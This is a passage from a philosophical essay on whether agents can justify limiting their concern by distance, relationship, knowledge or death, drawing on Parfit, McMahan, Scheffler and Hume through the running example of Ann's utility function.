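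Another defence appeals to compensation. Ann can accept an hour at the dentist because she will enjoy healthy teeth, but her healthy teeth can't compensate Ben for his hour there. Parfit agrees that a benefit to a stranger doesn't compensate someone for a burden, although a benefit to a person they love can. He denies that this settles whether one person's benefit can outweigh another's burden. Ben's pain may be a smaller evil than the one it prevents, even if he gets nothing in return.

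Parfit also doubts that a benefit at one time in a person's life always compensates for a burden at another. If a child bears a burden to benefit the adult he becomes, and the links between them are weak, the child may get little or no compensation. *Comments* (Parfit 1986) treats compensation between moments of one life as the same kind of problem as compensation between people.

Even if compensation works perfectly within a life, it only shows which trades leave Ann no worse off. When she gives up a holiday to protect the river for people not yet born, nobody repays her. Her choice is a sacrifice, but a clean river may still be worth something to her.

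None of these defences establishes how much more weight Ann should give herself. Sidgwick believed that there are no truths about the relative strength of self-interested and impartial reasons when they conflict. In *Conflicting reasons*, Parfit (2016) argues that such truths exist but are imprecise. He thinks moral reasons often decisively outweigh self-interested ones, but that we also often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what would make things go worse. If he is right, some weights are too selfish, but a designer choosing between counting others a tenth or a twelfth as much as the agent shouldn't expect an argument that favours either.

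### Nearness, relationship and knowledge

The plainest example of a spatial limit in Parfit's book is a man with what he calls Within-a-Mile-Altruism. The man gives generously if a flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, but not if they live a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about the people farther off, not as a policy to limit his spending. Parfit objects to the man's concern because it depends on a purely positional property and draws an arbitrary line. He doesn't think it irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about one's own community.

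A weight that declines gradually with distance has no sharp line, but it still depends on position. Parfit describes the pattern with a sharp line as imaginary, a crude version of an ordinary one, but some real behaviour comes fairly close to it. For example, the donors in Ziemann's experiments gave extra weight only to their immediate vicinity.

In a 1992 paper on discounting the future, Tyler Cowen and Parfit compare years with yards. Economists often count a harm for less the later it occurs, but hardly anyone would count it for a few per cent less with every yard between the victim and the person who caused it. At 1 per cent per yard, a death a mile away would count for about one fifty-millionth as much as a death on the doorstep. A discount of 5 per cent a year has the same effect in about 345 years. The comparison relies on the reader finding the rate per yard absurd, so it doesn't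 prove that distance is irrelevant. Perrings and Hannon do use a spatial discount rate, but it reflects how environmental effects spread, not how much distant victims matter.

Closeness often accompanies other things that give better reasons for partiality. Common-sense morality, as Parfit describes it, allows us to give priority to our children, parents, friends, pupils, patients, colleagues and fellow citizens, among others. None of these people are included simply because they live nearby. Suppose Ann's sister emigrates and a stranger rents the house next door. The stranger now lives closer, but Ann's relationship to each of them is the same as before. If Ann still prefers to help her sister, her concern was never based on distance.

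How much an agent knows about a distant effect is also separate from how much that effect matters. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that medicine will reach a patient on her street and 30 per cent sure that it will reach one abroad. Expected utility already makes the first gift worth three times as much. If she also gives the distant patient a weight of one third because she knows less about conditions there, the ratio becomes nine to one, and she has counted her ignorance twice. Jeremy Bentham said that we should consider how soon a pleasure will come, and the philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested that he may have meant only that nearer pleasures are generally more certain. Parfit notes the same mistake in this reading, which makes the advice about nearness redundant because Bentham had separately told his readers to consider certainty.

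Ann may also love a particular place. If she grew up on Mill Lane, she may still care about it after she moves away, much as she still cares about her sister. An attachment like this supports a fixed limit but not one that moves with her. A moving limit makes more sense for a role. In Parfit's example, a doctor has special obligations to her present patients but not to former patients who now have another doctor. Similarly, a magistrate who transfers to Bexley can reasonably stop attending to Aldham. Her duty is then to the people in her new district, and she would still have it if she took a holiday abroad.

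Suppose Ann has no tie to either of two strangers and is equally sure she can help each. If she still prefers to help the closer one, none of these reasons explains why.

### Is death bad for the person who dies?

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because when it comes that person no longer exists. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan calls the assumption behind this argument the Existence Requirement. It states that a person can be the subject of a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs.

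McMahan distinguishes it from two principles about experience. Under the Narrow Experience Requirement, an event can be bad for someone only if he experiences it as bad. Under the Wide Experience Requirement, the event need only make some difference to his experience, as death does by ending it. The table shows what can be bad for a person under each principle alone.

| Principle | His own death | Ridicule that he never discovers | The failure of his work after he dies |
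|---|---|---|---|
| Existence Requirement | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow Experience Requirement | No | No | No |
| Wide Experience Requirement | Yes | No | No |
| None of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual reply to Epicurus, which McMahan takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that death is bad because of the good things it prevents. Someone has to exist at the time to suffer a toothache, but not to suffer a loss of this kind. McMahan thinks the Existence Requirement wrongly extends a rule about ordinary misfortunes to the special case of death. He measures the loss by the life the person would otherwise have had.

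Ann's cut-off fits this account well. If she dies after ten years instead of thirty, her utility falls by the value of the twenty years she loses, v₁₁ + … + v₃₀, and the calculation doesn't require her to exist after her death.

It is not always clear what life the person would otherwise have had. McMahan describes a cavalry officer shot dead by a soldier called Ivan in the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer a few seconds later. Whether the officer lost a few seconds of life or several decades depends on which part of the cause of his death we imagine away. Someone assessing his death afterwards has to decide which part that is, but an agent making a choice can simply compare what would happen under each option. Spoiling Ivan's aim would give the officer a few more seconds of life, while keeping him out of the charge would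 give him decades.

McMahan also offers a fallback for readers who side with Epicurus. They can say that continuing to live is good for a person without being better for him than dying, because "better" would imply that dying was worse. A single utility function can't represent this distinction in Ann's preferences, because if she assigns 60 to living on and 0 to dying, she prefers living on.

### From "not bad for me" to "of no value to me"

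Even if Epicurus is right that neither Ann's death nor anything after it can be bad for her, it doesn't follow that she should be indifferent between the two wills. The people who will drink from the river will exist when the poison reaches them, so the poison can be bad for them even under the Existence Requirement. Ann exists when she signs, and she can want those people to be healthy. To conclude that the river is worthless to her, we would also have to assume that she values only what is good for herself.

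But her rule already values famine relief abroad, which does her no good. It is hard to see why the lack of benefit to her should matter only in the case of the river.

McMahan gives an example that makes the line at death look especially odd. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news will reach the island on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune depends on whether the collapse came shortly before or shortly after his death. Suppose instead that Ann dies on the island that Sunday, and that the clinic closes on either Saturday or Monday. She doesn't learn of the closure in either case, and a patient turned away on Monday is as ill as one turned away on Saturday. But a Saturday closure lowers her utility by the care that patients miss on Saturday and Sunday, while a Monday closure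 doesn't change it.

A hedonist, for whom only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, can avoid this result. If Ann cares only about her own experiences, neither closure matters to her, and nothing after her death does either, because her experiences end then. This is a good reason for a cut-off, but it would also exclude a famine abroad that she never hears about. The rule "the most good before I die" includes the famine, so the hedonist's reason can't justify it.

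Parfit describes a kind of desire that might give a reason to draw the line at death. For example, he might want to swim when the moon rises tonight, but only on condition that he still wants to then. If all of an agent's desires were conditional in this way, they would lapse at its death, and nothing later could fulfil or frustrate them. But they would also lapse whenever the agent lost interest, so the limit would be when the agent stops caring rather than when it dies.

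Many desires don't depend on our still having them when they are fulfilled. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed in her ambitions, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He also wants Venice never to be destroyed. Since he believes his death will be the end of him, he can't want this only on condition that he still wants it at the time. He wants Venice to survive whether or not its destruction would be bad for him. On one theory he considers, a flood in Venice after his death would be bad for him only if he had spent fifty years trying to save the city, because his life's work would then have failed.

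The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that such concerns are more important to people than they realise. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks the reader to suppose that she will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. He expects her to be dismayed, and to find many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, less worthwhile. In another case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more children are born. He expects a similar reaction, and this time grief for loved ones who die early can't explain it.

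Under Ann's cut-off, a cure that will arrive fifty years after her death is worth nothing, with or without the asteroid. If she gives up her research when she hears the news, because nobody will be alive to use the cure, she must have valued what happens after she dies.

Her dismay alone would be weaker evidence. A world that expects to end soon would be a gloomy place to live, and Ann may simply not want to spend her last years in it. We could separate these motives by offering her a choice. Either someone diverts the asteroid but Ann goes on believing that it will strike, or it will strike but she believes that someone has diverted it. If she cares only about how the rest of her life feels, she takes the false comfort. (Data on bequests leave a similar doubt about whether people care for their heirs or enjoy knowing that they have provided for them.)

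Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler that many things, such as listening to music or relieving someone's pain, would keep their value without later generations. This limits how much depends on them, but even one desire about what happens after her death shows that Ann's concerns do not all stop there. Another difficulty is that most people expect humanity to die out eventually and are not much troubled by it. Perhaps their concern continues past their deaths and then fades. Scheffler's cases also rely on predictions about how readers would react, and people often get such predictions wrong.

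### "That is simply what I want"

Ann can refuse to defend her limits. A utility function describes what an agent prefers, and she may say that preferences need no justification. The philosopher David Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be going against reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes anchovies and hates broccoli, and so has a good reason to buy the anchovies. A preference for one's own welfare might work in the same way.

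Against this reply, the encyclopedia notes that we aren't satisfied when someone who favours blue-eyed people says only that he likes them. It adds that some people may have no strong preference for their own welfare, and the reply doesn't support egoism for them. Ann's preferences can explain why she acts as she does, but they don't show that anyone else ought to favour himself, his neighbourhood or his lifetime.

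Parfit rejects Hume's view because he thinks there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. He describes a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about who will suffer. Parfit concludes that the man's pattern of concern is irrational.

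A follower of Hume can explain part of what is wrong here. When Tuesday comes, the man minds the pain like anyone else, so he will regret a plan he made on Monday, and others can exploit this reversal in his preferences. But this doesn't explain the man who cares about people within a mile of his home. As long as he doesn't move, his preferences stay the same, and he may never regret them. Hume's followers have to accept that he makes no mistake, while Parfit says he does. A utility function can represent his preferences equally well whoever is right.

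Parfit applies the word "irrational" to anything open to rational criticism, and he allows that such criticism comes in degrees, which makes the disagreement a little smaller.

Some objections to arbitrary limits don't require rejecting Hume, because a limit may not reflect a preference at all. Suppose a designer programs a machine to help people within a kilometre of Ann's home, and Ann wouldn't mind if he made it 1.2 km. She can't justify excluding a patient who lives 1.1 km away by saying "that is simply what I want", because the designer chose the boundary and she has no preference for it.

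Ann may also have adopted a limit because of a belief. Hume himself allowed that we can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false supposition. If she ignores distant people because she thinks help never reaches them, evidence that it does should change what she does. If she ignores the time after her death because Epicurus convinced her that death is not an evil, someone can point out that his conclusion is only about what is bad for her.

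An agent that limits what it values may also wish it had different preferences. Hume called his own tendency to favour immediate pleasures a "natural infirmity" that he might very much regret. An agent that regrets a limit can't defend that limit by saying it is satisfied with its preferences. Parfit assumes that Proximus has no such regrets, because otherwise the comparison with a contented egoist would be unfair.

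The people beyond the limit also have a complaint. Parfit says that a complete lack of concern for others may not be irrational, though it is deplorable. If Ann signs the will that poisons the river, the people downstream can say that she has wronged them without accusing her of faulty reasoning. She cannot answer that complaint by sincerely reporting what she wanted.
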